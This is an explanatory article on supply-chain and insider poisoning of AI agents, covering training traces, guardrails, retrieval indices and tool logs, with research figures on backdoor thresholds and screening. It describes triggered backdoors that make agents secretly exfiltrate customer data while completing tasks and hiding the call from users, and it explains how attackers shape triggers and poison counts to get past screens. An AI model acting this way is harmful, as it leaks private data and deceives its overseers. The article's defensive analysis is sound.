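# Supply-chain and insider poisoning of AI agents: training data, guardrails, retrieval indices and tool registries

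## The parts of an agent and who can change them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as a search, a database query or an email. Hardly any companies that use agents build every part themselves. The model comes from one firm, the training examples perhaps from another and the tools from a public catalogue, while the company's own staff write the instructions and the reference documents. Poisoning means altering one of these parts so that the agent later behaves as the attacker wants. It is a supply-chain attack if the altered part comes from a supplier, and an insider attack if someone with legitimate access inside the company alters it. A common aim of both is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

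According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application in generative AI, more so than in older machine learning. Governments have begun to treat this as a supply-chain problem. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published their first joint guidance on agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). TechInformed reported that the agencies note in the guidance that agents may rely on third-party tools, external components and packages that load while the agent runs.

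### A retail support agent, part by part

Suppose an online retailer runs a support agent. A customer writes that a parcel is going to an old address. The agent looks up the customer's record, searches the help articles for the rule on changing an order, makes the change, emails a confirmation and saves a note for next time.

The model at the centre of the agent is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The retailer can download the weights from a model publisher or rent the model from an API operator, a company that runs the model on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. An API operator can replace the model overnight, and the retailer would have to run tests to notice. Downloaded weights usually come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template runs on every message, though it is easy to mistake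 for a formatting file.

A general-purpose model will probably handle the retailer's order system clumsily, so the retailer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For an agent, that dataset consists of traces, each a recorded sequence of what an agent saw and did on one task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) writes a trace as a list of pairs, (o₁, a₁) up to (o_T, a_T), where each o is an observation (a web page, a tool's output, an instruction) and each a is the action that followed. The retailer may buy traces from a data vendor, have human annotators produce them, or record a stronger "teacher" model working through tasks. The model in training learns to repeat the recorded action when it meets a similar observation, so a trace in which a customer's record is sent to a stranger's server teaches the model to do the same.

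Everything else is text and software around the model. An employee writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session. The help articles sit in a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents whose passages the system fetches and adds to the model's input. Anyone who can edit the retailer's help wiki can therefore change what the agent reads. A memory policy sets what the agent stores about past sessions, how long it keeps that information and when it reads it back. The retailer's engineers write the policy, but much of the stored content comes from customers.

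The order lookup and the email sender are tools. Agents often connect to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The retailer may install some of its tools from a tool registry, a catalogue that agents or their owners can install from. A tool's publisher writes both its code and the description the model uses to decide when to call it. A registry may also offer skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for tasks such as processing a return.

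The last part is the guardrail, a separate model or set of rules that inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. A guardrail team, in-house or at a vendor, decides what it should catch. The team has to monitor the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the guardrail wrongly flags, because a guardrail that blocks half of all legitimate refunds will soon be switched off.

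These outer parts are separate from the model's weights, which an attacker may not need to change. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieved documents, outside APIs and tools as dependencies that the agent picks up while it runs, much as a program depends on its libraries. Anyone who can alter one of these dependencies can steer the agent without breaking into anything.

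### Who has access to what

NIST sorts attackers by what they control: the training data, the model, the resources the model takes in while running, or only the ability to send it queries. In the retailer's case, a data vendor controls training data and a model publisher controls the model. Wiki editors and tool publishers control resources the model takes in while running. Every customer can send queries, and a customer whose order notes end up in the agent's input also controls a small part of those resources.

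A malicious supplier alters a part before it reaches the retailer and never needs to log in to the retailer's systems, but does need some knowledge of the target. Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what the agent observes and which actions it can take, but cannot see the weights or the particular training run. The attacker needs to know the available actions because a training example that calls a non-existent tool teaches nothing useful. Some suppliers also keep their access after delivery. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes once-trustworthy tools whose operators, or whoever has compromised them, later secretly change the underlying functions.

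A malicious employee starts from a much better position, knowing the names of the tools, where the customer records are and which logs anyone reads. The employee may also have permission to edit the prompt, the index or the memory policy directly, and the change looks like routine work. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, attributes such acts to personal gain or grievance, and adds a collusive variety in which an outside criminal recruits someone on the staff. It defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors and vendors, so a data vendor with an account on the retailer's systems would count as one.

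The careless curator has the same permissions as the malicious employee but does not intend harm. This person picks which traces go into training, or imports a few thousand forum posts into the help index without reading them. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accident. The difference matters for disciplining and training staff, but it matters less for the agent's behavior, because the agent will fetch a bad article regardless of why someone let it in. Vetting staff for bad intentions will not identify the careless curator.

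An outsider can also take over a trusted account, such as a wiki editor's login or a tool publisher's registry credentials. In Security Magazine, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust lists compromised insiders separately from malicious and negligent ones. The intruder has the same access as the account's owner until the theft is noticed, but usually lacks the owner's knowledge of the organization. The intruder's changes appear in the edit history under the owner's name. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* quotes another security executive as saying that an insider may be "completely unaware that they are helping an attacker."

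Official advice on insider threats does not yet really cover these risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, and the new material on AI covers AI used to manipulate or deceive. That is a different threat from an employee quietly editing what an agent reads.

### A backdoor is a policy with two branches

The nastiest thing any of these people can plant is a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the word, phrase or situation that switches the backdoor on. Boisvert and colleagues define it through the agent's policy, meaning the rule π that takes an observation o and gives the next action (strictly, a probability for each possible action). With a trigger t, the poisoned policy is

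π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = π*(o) otherwise.

π* is the normal policy the retailer wanted, and π† is the attacker's. The observation includes everything the agent can read, so the trigger can be in a tool's output or a customer's record, where the person chatting with the agent never sees it. The clean split between the two policies is an idealisation for a real model. When the trigger appears, the model follows π† with some probability, which the attacker tries to push close to one. In a chat template or a tool, however, the split can be an actual "if" statement in a few lines of code.

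Boisvert and colleagues print a poisoned trace from a retail agent much like this one. A customer asks whether an address is right, and the lookup returns a record with a routine privacy notice that acts as the trigger. The agent calls a tool that sends customer details to an outside server before completing a change to the customer's order.

That last step makes the poisoning hard to catch. A poisoned agent's task success rate is the share of test tasks it completes correctly, and its attack success rate is the share in which it performs the attacker's action. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both are high. On tests without the trigger, the agent follows π* and passes. On a task with the trigger, it leaks the data but still gets the order right, so the customer has no complaint and the dashboard shows another solved case. This works only if the malicious action is compatible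 with the task. When the same researchers trained a web agent to go to an attacker's site instead, it mostly stopped finishing its tasks.

The attack success rate is also harder for the retailer to measure than the task success rate. The retailer can calculate the task success rate at any time from its own tests, but measuring the attack success rate requires giving the agent the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Random spot checks are likely to miss a rare trigger. If it appears in one session in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen sessions has about an 18% chance of seeing it.

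### What a leak needs

A backdoor does not leak data by itself. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The retail agent has all three in normal use, because it reads customer records, reads whatever customers write, and sends email.

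Willison had in mind attackers who slip instructions into something the agent reads, so the second condition must be broadened to cover poisoned parts. If bad training traces have planted a backdoor in the weights, a harmless-looking phrase can trigger it without any hostile instruction. The cause need not be hostile either. If a memory policy reads back notes from the wrong customer's sessions, the agent can send out private data in an ordinary reply. Exfiltration therefore needs private data within the agent's reach, something that causes the agent to send it, and an outbound channel.

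The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. He also faults MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, since a tool that is safe alone may give the agent the last of the three capabilities an attacker needs to steal data.

A leakage channel consists of a source of private data, a path through the agent and an exit to the outside. One such channel runs from the customer records through the lookup tool to the outgoing email. Another runs from the memory of one customer's session to a reply in another's. To find out whether a channel is leaking, the retailer can plant a canary, a fake secret whose appearance outside the system proves a leak. For example, it can add an invented customer with a real mailbox to the records. If a stranger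 ever writes to that mailbox, the records have leaked.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar scheme, in which an attacker needs a "source" and a "sink". The source is a way to influence the system, rather than a store of data, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer assumes some customers will deceive the worker, so it uses the payment system to cap how much each worker can refund.

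### Poison that stays and instructions that pass

Poisoned training puts a backdoor in the model's weights, and it is present in every later session. It remains even if the retailer rewrites the prompt, rebuilds the index and wipes the memory, and nobody can find it by reading the weights file.

Poison in text works differently from poison in a model's weights. A doctored help article, tool description or memory entry takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, and a person can also read it and delete it. It reaches the agent through a non-parametric change, meaning one that leaves the weights as they were, such as a new prompt, index, tool or memory policy. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST explains, so a model may obey a sentence in a help article that is phrased as an order.

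A one-off prompt injection exploits the same weakness. OpenAI describes prompt injection as instructions placed in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. If a customer's email contains such an instruction and the agent reads the email once, the harm may be serious, but it ends with the session and leaves nothing to clean up in the agent. The harm can outlast the session if the agent saves the instruction to memory or if the session's trace is used in the next round of fine-tuning. MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques lists the first case as *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, in which an attacker gets a model to store instructions or preferences that persistently change the agent's behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues regard persistence through training as the main difference between their attacks and an ordinary injection.

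Official documents use "poisoning" in a narrower sense. NIST reserves the term for interference with training and classifies altered run-time text as indirect prompt injection. Much of the research on agents also uses the terms "memory poisoning" and "tool poisoning", and this wider sense is more useful to someone who has to protect the whole agent from tampering.

### How poison arrives and how it acts

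Labels like "supply-chain attack" and "malicious skill" mix up how the poison arrived with what it does once it is there. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 98 sources, separates the two. It treats the supply chain as a delivery channel and sorts 284 distinct attacks by causal mechanism into eight classes, including prompt injection, tool manipulation, memory and retrieval poisoning, and backdoors. For each attack, it separately records what access the attacker needed, how the content was delivered, where it entered and what made it take effect.

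The separation helps the retailer in two ways. A false help article may come from a bribed employee, a stolen login or a careless bulk import, and each calls for a different response to the person involved. The article has the same effect in all three cases, so one check on the index could catch it. Conversely, a single skill package can carry a written instruction that the model follows or code that the computer runs. Truong-Le and colleagues count those as two attacks, and a scanner built for one may well miss the other.

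Their counts also show how often the moment of insertion and the moment of harm lie apart:

| Where the poison goes in | When it takes effect | Attacks in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description or schema | When the agent selects or calls the tool | 33 |
| Outside content, such as a web page | At once, as the agent processes it | 28 |
| Skill package or file | When its code runs or is built | 22 |
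| Model weights, add-on weights or template | When the trigger appears | 13 |
| Skill package or file | On installation, loading or update | 11 |
| The path by which memories are written | When the agent recalls the memory | 10 |

These figures reflect what researchers have written about, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of how common each attack is in practice. Classifying the attacks also takes judgement. Two people coded the sources independently and found 280 and 251 attacks, of which only 164 matched. Where both had assigned a class to the same attack, they agreed 79% of the time. In one disputed case, a backdoor took effect while the agent was using a tool, and one coder classed it as a tool attack. It was finally classed as a backdoor because the tool was only where the damage appeared. For the retailer, this means that replacing the tool would have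 left the backdoor in place.

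## Screening training traces and the people who supply them

Suppose the retailer buys 4,000 traces of support conversations to fine-tune its agent, and one of its suppliers wants the customer records. The supplier delivers mostly good work but poisons about a hundred of the traces in the way shown earlier, with a harmless-looking phrase in a tool's output followed by a call that sends the customer's details to an outside server.

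Fine-tuning does the rest. It adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce a loss,

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ),

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of observation and action. The loss is large wherever the model gives the recorded action a low probability. Before training, the model gives the outside call almost no probability, so the poisoned steps pull hard on the weights. But if the model made that call everywhere, the loss on the clean traces would shoot up. The cheapest way out is to make the call only after the phrase, which is the two-branch policy the supplier wanted.

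The model also learns not to mention the call. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made poisoned traces by copying clean coding conversations, changing the year in the system date and adding one command that uploads the user's credentials. They left the agent's reply to the user unchanged, so it never mentioned the upload. After training, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload in the standard test, whereas the original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. A reviewer who reads only the agent's replies will therefore see no sign of the upload.

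### One hundred traces out of four thousand

Boisvert and colleagues measured how many poisoned traces a supplier needs. They first used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct as the agent and GPT-4o as the customer, they ran 500 retail tasks ten times each and kept the successful runs, leaving 4,000 clean samples. They added poisoned traces like the supplier's and fine-tuned all the weights of two smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They then tested both models on 115 other retail tasks, three times each.

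The second setting was WebArena, where an agent operates websites through a browser. The researchers started with an existing training set of 45,000 observation-action pairs. They copied some of the clean pairs, added a page element that the agent would read but a human visitor would not see, and replaced the recorded action with a call that sends the user's goal to a remote server. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on 165 tasks, running each task twice.

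On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect. With 80, the agent leaked data in 1.02% of tasks, and with 100 (2.5% of the clean set), it leaked data in 97.13%. On WebArena, the smallest number of poisoned traces with any effect was 225 (0.5%), and 454 (1%) gave an attack success rate of 99.1%.

The poison's effect is almost all-or-nothing, depending on whether the amount in the data passes a threshold. Removing half of the poison may therefore eliminate the effect or leave it unchanged. The curator can't tell which, because they don't know how much poison there was to begin with.

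The poisoned agents also improved enough at their tasks to look worth buying. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned models as matching the clean ones, which is a bit generous for a gap of six points, though the gap does not grow with more poison, as the model with 50% poison scored 39.1%. The retailer would not have a cleanly trained version to compare with and would see only that the agent had improved by 13 points.

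Using a larger model did not protect against the attack. With 200 poisoned traces (5%), the attack success rate was 47% for the 3-billion-parameter model and between 99.6% and 99.8% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's rate reached 99.7% when the poisoned share rose to 25%. Poisoned traces bought for one department can also cause leaks in another. After training on poisoned retail traces at the 5% rate, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82% of airline tasks when the trigger appeared, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter agent.

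The kind of trigger mattered much more than its length. In the web setting at a 5% poison rate, a 100-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word) made of ordinary text about accessibility worked in 98.2% of tasks, while one made of random-looking identifiers worked in only 8.4%. Raising the poison rate to 25% brought the random trigger up to 59%, but the agent's task success rate fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. A 500-token version of the readable trigger still worked 90.9% of the time at a 5% poison rate. These results make screening harder, because attackers have reason to avoid the gibberish that a reader would notice.

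### A number or a share?

The retailer could try to reduce the danger by adding more clean traces. Even if 100 bad traces in 4,000 are enough to do harm, 100 in 40,000 may be harmless. Boisvert and colleagues' results cannot settle this, because within each benchmark they changed the amount of poison and kept the clean data roughly fixed, so the number and share of bad traces rose together.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence against the idea that clean data dilutes poison, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to create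 a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

They found much the same in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the answer into German passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, they fitted the formula

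ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 50% success takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the weak dependence on n is plain in the raw results too.

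This makes sense given how the loss works. A clean trace without the trigger contains no evidence about what to do when the trigger is present, so adding more such traces does not contradict the poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors that make agents take actions would follow the same rule. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this in 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. They saw none installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Grouping the runs by the poisoned share of the data showed no steady trend.

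| Setting | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Retail agent, Boisvert and colleagues | 40 (no effect) | 100 (97% success) |
| Web agent, Boisvert and colleagues | Fewer than 225 | 454 (99% success) |
| Gibberish after pretraining, Souly and colleagues | 100 | 250 |
| Switch to German after fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues | Fewer than 50 | 50 to 90 (over 80% success) |
| Coding agent that uploads credentials, Pallakonda and colleagues | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in most runs |

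The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant within a setting but differs about tenfold between settings, so neither 100 nor 250 can serve as a safety limit for other agents. One reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The trigger probably matters as well, since a single changed year is much easier to overlook than a paragraph of text. The training method may also matter, because Pallakonda and colleagues trained small add-on weights while Boisvert and colleagues changed the whole model. Chance also affects the result. At one setting near the threshold, four of Pallakonda and colleagues' runs that differed only in random seed had almost the same final training loss, but their attack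 success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which contributed samples make a model reveal private data from its fine-tuning set. With 100 poisoned samples, the near-verbatim extraction rate stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, which is further evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters, not just their share of the dataset.

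The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden in the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clean data can therefore help the attacker, because the model learns from it when not to misbehave.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a more extreme case of this. They told a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the lists. That copy never answered in German. But a copy fine-tuned on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else.

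Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training tends to tie the German to writing numbers. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The experiment did not involve agents or tool calls, but it casts doubt on one natural check, fine-tuning a throwaway model on a single supplier's traces to see whether it misbehaves. The batch might pass that test and become dangerous only once the retailer mixes it with other suppliers' traces.

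For some attacks, the share of poisoned examples seems to be a better measure of the risk than their number. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which aims to make a model bring up a chosen subject, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. For triggered data leaks, however, the evidence favours the number, so a retailer would mostly waste its money by buying more clean data to reduce the risk.

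An attacker may not need traces. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that documents which merely state, as fact, that a certain trigger goes with a certain action can lead the finished agent to take that action when the trigger appears. These documents made up only a tiny fraction of the pretraining text. A screen that looks only for bad tool calls in traces would miss them.

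### Guardrails as data screens

If a curator cannot dilute the poisoned data, the obvious way to find it is to run a guardrail model, already trained to recognise dangerous content, over the dataset before fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues tried four such models. The table gives each one's true positive rate (the share of poisoned items it flagged) and false positive rate.

| Guardrail | Web agent: true positives | Web agent: false positives | Retail agent: true positives | Retail agent: false positives |
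|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

These are terrible results. On the retail data, each guardrail flagged clean material at a higher rate than poisoned material. The last guardrail had the best detection rate, so its effect is worth working out for a retailer with 4,000 clean traces and 100 poisoned ones, assuming the rates are per trace.

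The screen catches 7.8% of the 100 poisoned traces, or about 8, and misses 92. It also flags 51.8% of the 4,000 clean traces, or 2,072. If the retailer discards everything flagged, it keeps 1,928 clean traces, and the share of poison in the dataset rises from 2.4% to about 4.6%. If people check the flagged traces instead, they must read 2,080 to find 8, which takes 173 hours at five minutes each. In the tests, 80 poisoned traces did almost nothing and 100 worked nearly every time, so the effect of the remaining 92 is unknown. A supplier who expected the screen could have sent 109 poisoned traces and had about 100 survive.

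The guardrail raised so many false alarms because τ-Bench conversations are full of addresses and card details. The poisoned traces contain those too, so the 7.8% detection rate is surprisingly low. In a related test, on poison that enters while a teacher model is collecting traces, Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the right turn of the conversation. If they did the same here, discarding every flagged trace would remove about half of the poisoned ones by accident and leave around 48, close to the harmless 40. But the retailer would also lose half of its good data, just as if it had discarded traces at random, and the supplier could restore the attack by sending about 210 poisoned traces instead of 100.

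A useful screen would have to be far better. To leave only 40 poisoned traces, it must catch 60% of them if the supplier sends 100, 80% if the supplier sends 200, and 96% if the supplier sends 1,000.

The guardrails fail because each step looks harmless out of context. A privacy notice in a customer record is normal, and retailers send customer data to another company's server whenever they book a courier. The call is wrong here because nobody asked for it in this conversation. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector for hijacked agents, gives the example of a forwarded document. Forwarding it may be routine or a leak, depending on whether the recipient is one of the user's contacts, which the text of the step does not show. DriftNet therefore receives the user's organisation and contact list along with the trace.

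Reading the whole trace at once is an improvement, and *BraveGuard* (2026) trains guardrails to do so because an action's safety may depend on which files the agent opened earlier. Older guardrails can struggle to do this. In the tests for *AgentDoG* (2026), another whole-trace guardrail, one competitor could take in only 8,192 tokens and failed on full traces. Splitting a long trace into turns makes it fit, but the guardrail then judges each turn without the earlier context.

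A model that judges the full trace can still be wrong. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent followed an instruction in the email to forward a private itinerary to a third party. Two models trained to judge whole traces called this safe because they treated the instruction as a legitimate part of the task. A judge needs information about who is entitled to instruct the agent, as well as a record of what happened.

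### Careless curation

Many developers do not look for malicious traces. They mainly filter by success, running the agent on many tasks and training on the runs that passed. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard way to train agents. It is a sensible way to remove incompetent traces, but it keeps stealthy poisoned traces because those runs also complete their tasks.

In *Marathoner* (2026), a teacher model worked through 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, with network access switched on in every sandbox. The developers kept the 40,820 runs that passed all of their unit tests and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. Unit tests check the final result, so a run in which the agent completed the task but also sent a file over the network would have passed. There is no sign that any of these traces were poisoned.

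Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, found that a success filter can let through runs in which the agent also served an attacker. Yu ran an agent on office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool outputs contained hostile instructions, then checked the successful runs against a written security policy. Seventy-one of them included a call that the policy forbade. In 26 of those, the user had asked for the action and the policy was too strict. In the other 45, the agent completed the task but also did something an attacker wanted.

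Using public trace sets without inspecting them is risky even if nobody has tampered with them. *Act Wisely* (2026) found traces in public tool-use data in which broken code returned the correct output, and others in which the agent ignored an error message and made up the right answer. Such traces teach an agent to disregard what its tools return, and they suggest that few people read the data closely before publishing it. If faults this visible survive in a popular dataset, so could an extra tool call that an attacker added to one trace in a hundred.

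*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing the harmful actions from a suspicious dataset does not make the rest safe to train on. It compares the effects of training a 70-billion-parameter model on traces with openly harmful tool calls, on the same traces with the harmful actions removed, and on traces that were harmless from the start. If a supplier is caught planting harmful actions, it is safer to drop everything from that supplier.

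### What a curator can check

The simplest rule is to limit how many traces any one supplier may contribute. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because the number of poisoned traces matters more to an attack than their share of the data. A 2.5% cap would let one supplier provide 100 traces in a set of 4,000, which was enough for the retail attack, and 1,000 in a set of 40,000.

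A fixed limit would be expensive, though, because holding every supplier to 40 traces would mean finding a hundred suppliers for a set of 4,000. Three suppliers working together, or one person with three accounts, could still deliver 120 traces. No published study seems to have tested supplier limits against poisoned traces, and a realistic limit would probably be too loose to stop an attack by itself. It might make more sense to limit how many traces may share the same unusual action, whoever sent them.

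A curator can enforce such limits only if source records give the origin of every trace. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Writer, which builds models for businesses, names each dataset to encode where the tasks came from, which teacher models produced the traces and what infrastructure they ran on. Each trace then passes through a structural filter, a model that checks whether the task succeeded, and a panel of two models that decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove it. Writer acknowledges that it designed these filters for quality. They remove looping and off-task behaviour, but nobody has shown that they would stop a trace that completes its task and contains one extra call. Source records do not detect poison either, but they let a company remove everything one supplier contributed and retrain.

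Duplicate checks look promising for the attacks described so far, because the researchers made their poisoned examples by copying. On WebArena, each poisoned pair was a clean pair with an added page element and a different action. In *SilentCall*, the two versions of a conversation differed only in the date and one command. If both versions are in the dataset, a program that lines up near-identical traces will show the reviewer the malicious call. A real supplier can avoid this by writing fresh traces. Repeating the trigger is harder to avoid, since the model has to see it many times. A curator could search for phrases that recur across traces and are nearly always followed by the same rare tool call. None of the studies above tried either search, so this is an educated guess.

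A more technical approach examines how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of the loss for one example at a time, meaning the direction in which that example pushes the weights. They break the gradient down into its 16 strongest components, scale their strengths to proportions p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to one, and calculate

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

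H is near 0 if one component dominates and near 1 if the push is spread evenly across components. The idea is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it a new link between trigger and response, which spreads the push over more directions. A high H therefore suggests that an example is poisoned.

In tests on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, GradSentry caught every poisoned example, and the trained models showed no backdoor. But on one dataset, its scores imply that only a little over half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A bigger concern is that it may not work on agents. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the poison was a fixed line inviting the user to click a link, attached to a short answer. An agent's trace may run to thousands of tokens with a single bad call in the middle, and that call's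 effect on the gradient could be too small to detect among the rest. Zhao and colleagues did not test GradSentry on such traces.

Traces can be replayed in two ways. The first is to rerun the recorded actions in a sealed environment and compare the results. This should expose broken code that the trace recorded as working, but it would not expose a leak that works exactly as recorded unless somebody is watching the network. The second, which Yu tested, is to run a rule checker over the stored trace. The checker records which facts came from the user and which came from tools, and it never treats a tool's output as the user's permission. A rule can then forbid, for example, a payment to anyone the user did not name.

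The checker achieved little as a filter. Fine-tuning only on successful runs cut the share of test runs with a forbidden call from 37.2% to 30.8%, and keeping only those that also obeyed the rules cut it to 28.8%. The share dropped to 10.3% only when Yu used the forbidden runs as examples of what to avoid, but the agent's success rate on travel tasks that required it to change something then fell from 64% to zero. Yu was trying to make an agent resist hostile instructions, however, and nobody had planted a backdoor in the data. Against a backdoor, a filter only has to push the number of poisoned traces below the threshold. The same checker might do that well if its rules cover the malicious call.

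The last check is to flag every outbound call that the user's request does not explain. Pallakonda and colleagues came closest to testing this. They built their monitor to watch a running agent, but evaluated it on the conversations they had used to train their poisoned models, so it was in effect screening training data. A small classifier rates each tool call as safe, doubtful or critical, and a language model then checks the critical calls against the conversation to see whether the request justified them. Together they caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

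This is much better than any of the four guardrails did, for two reasons that a buyer should keep in mind. First, every malicious call in the test was the same command, which uploads credentials and so looks dangerous even out of context. A call to a retailer's data-sharing tool may not. Second, the false positive rate is per call. If a trace has ten calls and the errors are independent, about 16% of clean traces will contain at least one false alarm, or about 640 of 4,000. That is still a manageable number to review compared with 2,072, particularly if most of the malicious traces are also flagged.

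A cruder version may be the best place for a retailer to start. The retailer can extract every web address, email recipient and storage location to which the agent sends anything in the traces, sort them by frequency and have someone who knows the business read the list. In Boisvert and colleagues' attack, the data always went to an address the attacker chose, so that address would have shown up about a hundred times. The method fails if the stolen data leaves through a service the retailer already uses, such as when the agent sends it through the retailer's own email system to a plausible-looking recipient.

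## Protecting the logs that become training data

A retailer that does not trust trace suppliers can record its own traces. A strong teacher model handles real or simulated customer requests, and the retailer logs every step, keeps the successful runs and fine-tunes a smaller, cheaper student model on them. No trace supplier has access to the dataset, but the tools, websites and network services that the teacher uses still affect what it contains.

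Suppose a customer asks a retailer to change a delivery address. The retailer's software sends the request to the teacher through an API router, or gateway, which accepts model requests in one format and forwards them to whichever model provider the retailer has chosen. The provider runs the model and returns a tool call, such as an order lookup, through the router. The retailer's software executes the call, receives a customer record, and sends that record through the router with the next request. The cycle repeats until the order is right. Either the router or the retailer's software logs each step, and weeks later someone turns the log into training examples.

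An attacker can interfere at three points along this path:

| Where the change happens | What the attacker must control | What the log then contains |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's output or a web page | One tool or page that the teacher uses | Misleading text, then a bad action that the teacher really took |
| The router, on the way back from the model | The router, or another router behind it | A normal observation, then an action that the model never chose |
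| The stored log | Permission to edit the records | Whatever the attacker wants, while the live service works normally |

One company may hold two of these positions. LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, can also log every request, so the same program can carry the traffic and record it.

### Misleading the teacher

Boisvert and colleagues call the first kind of interference environment poisoning. The attacker takes an ordinary observation o and adds a trigger t and an injected instruction j, chosen so that the teacher's policy π_σ will very probably produce the malicious action a†:

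π_σ(o, t, j) = a†.

The retailer's own logging then records the observation and the action together, and the student learns the pair like any other. The attacker needs no access to the dataset or the training code.

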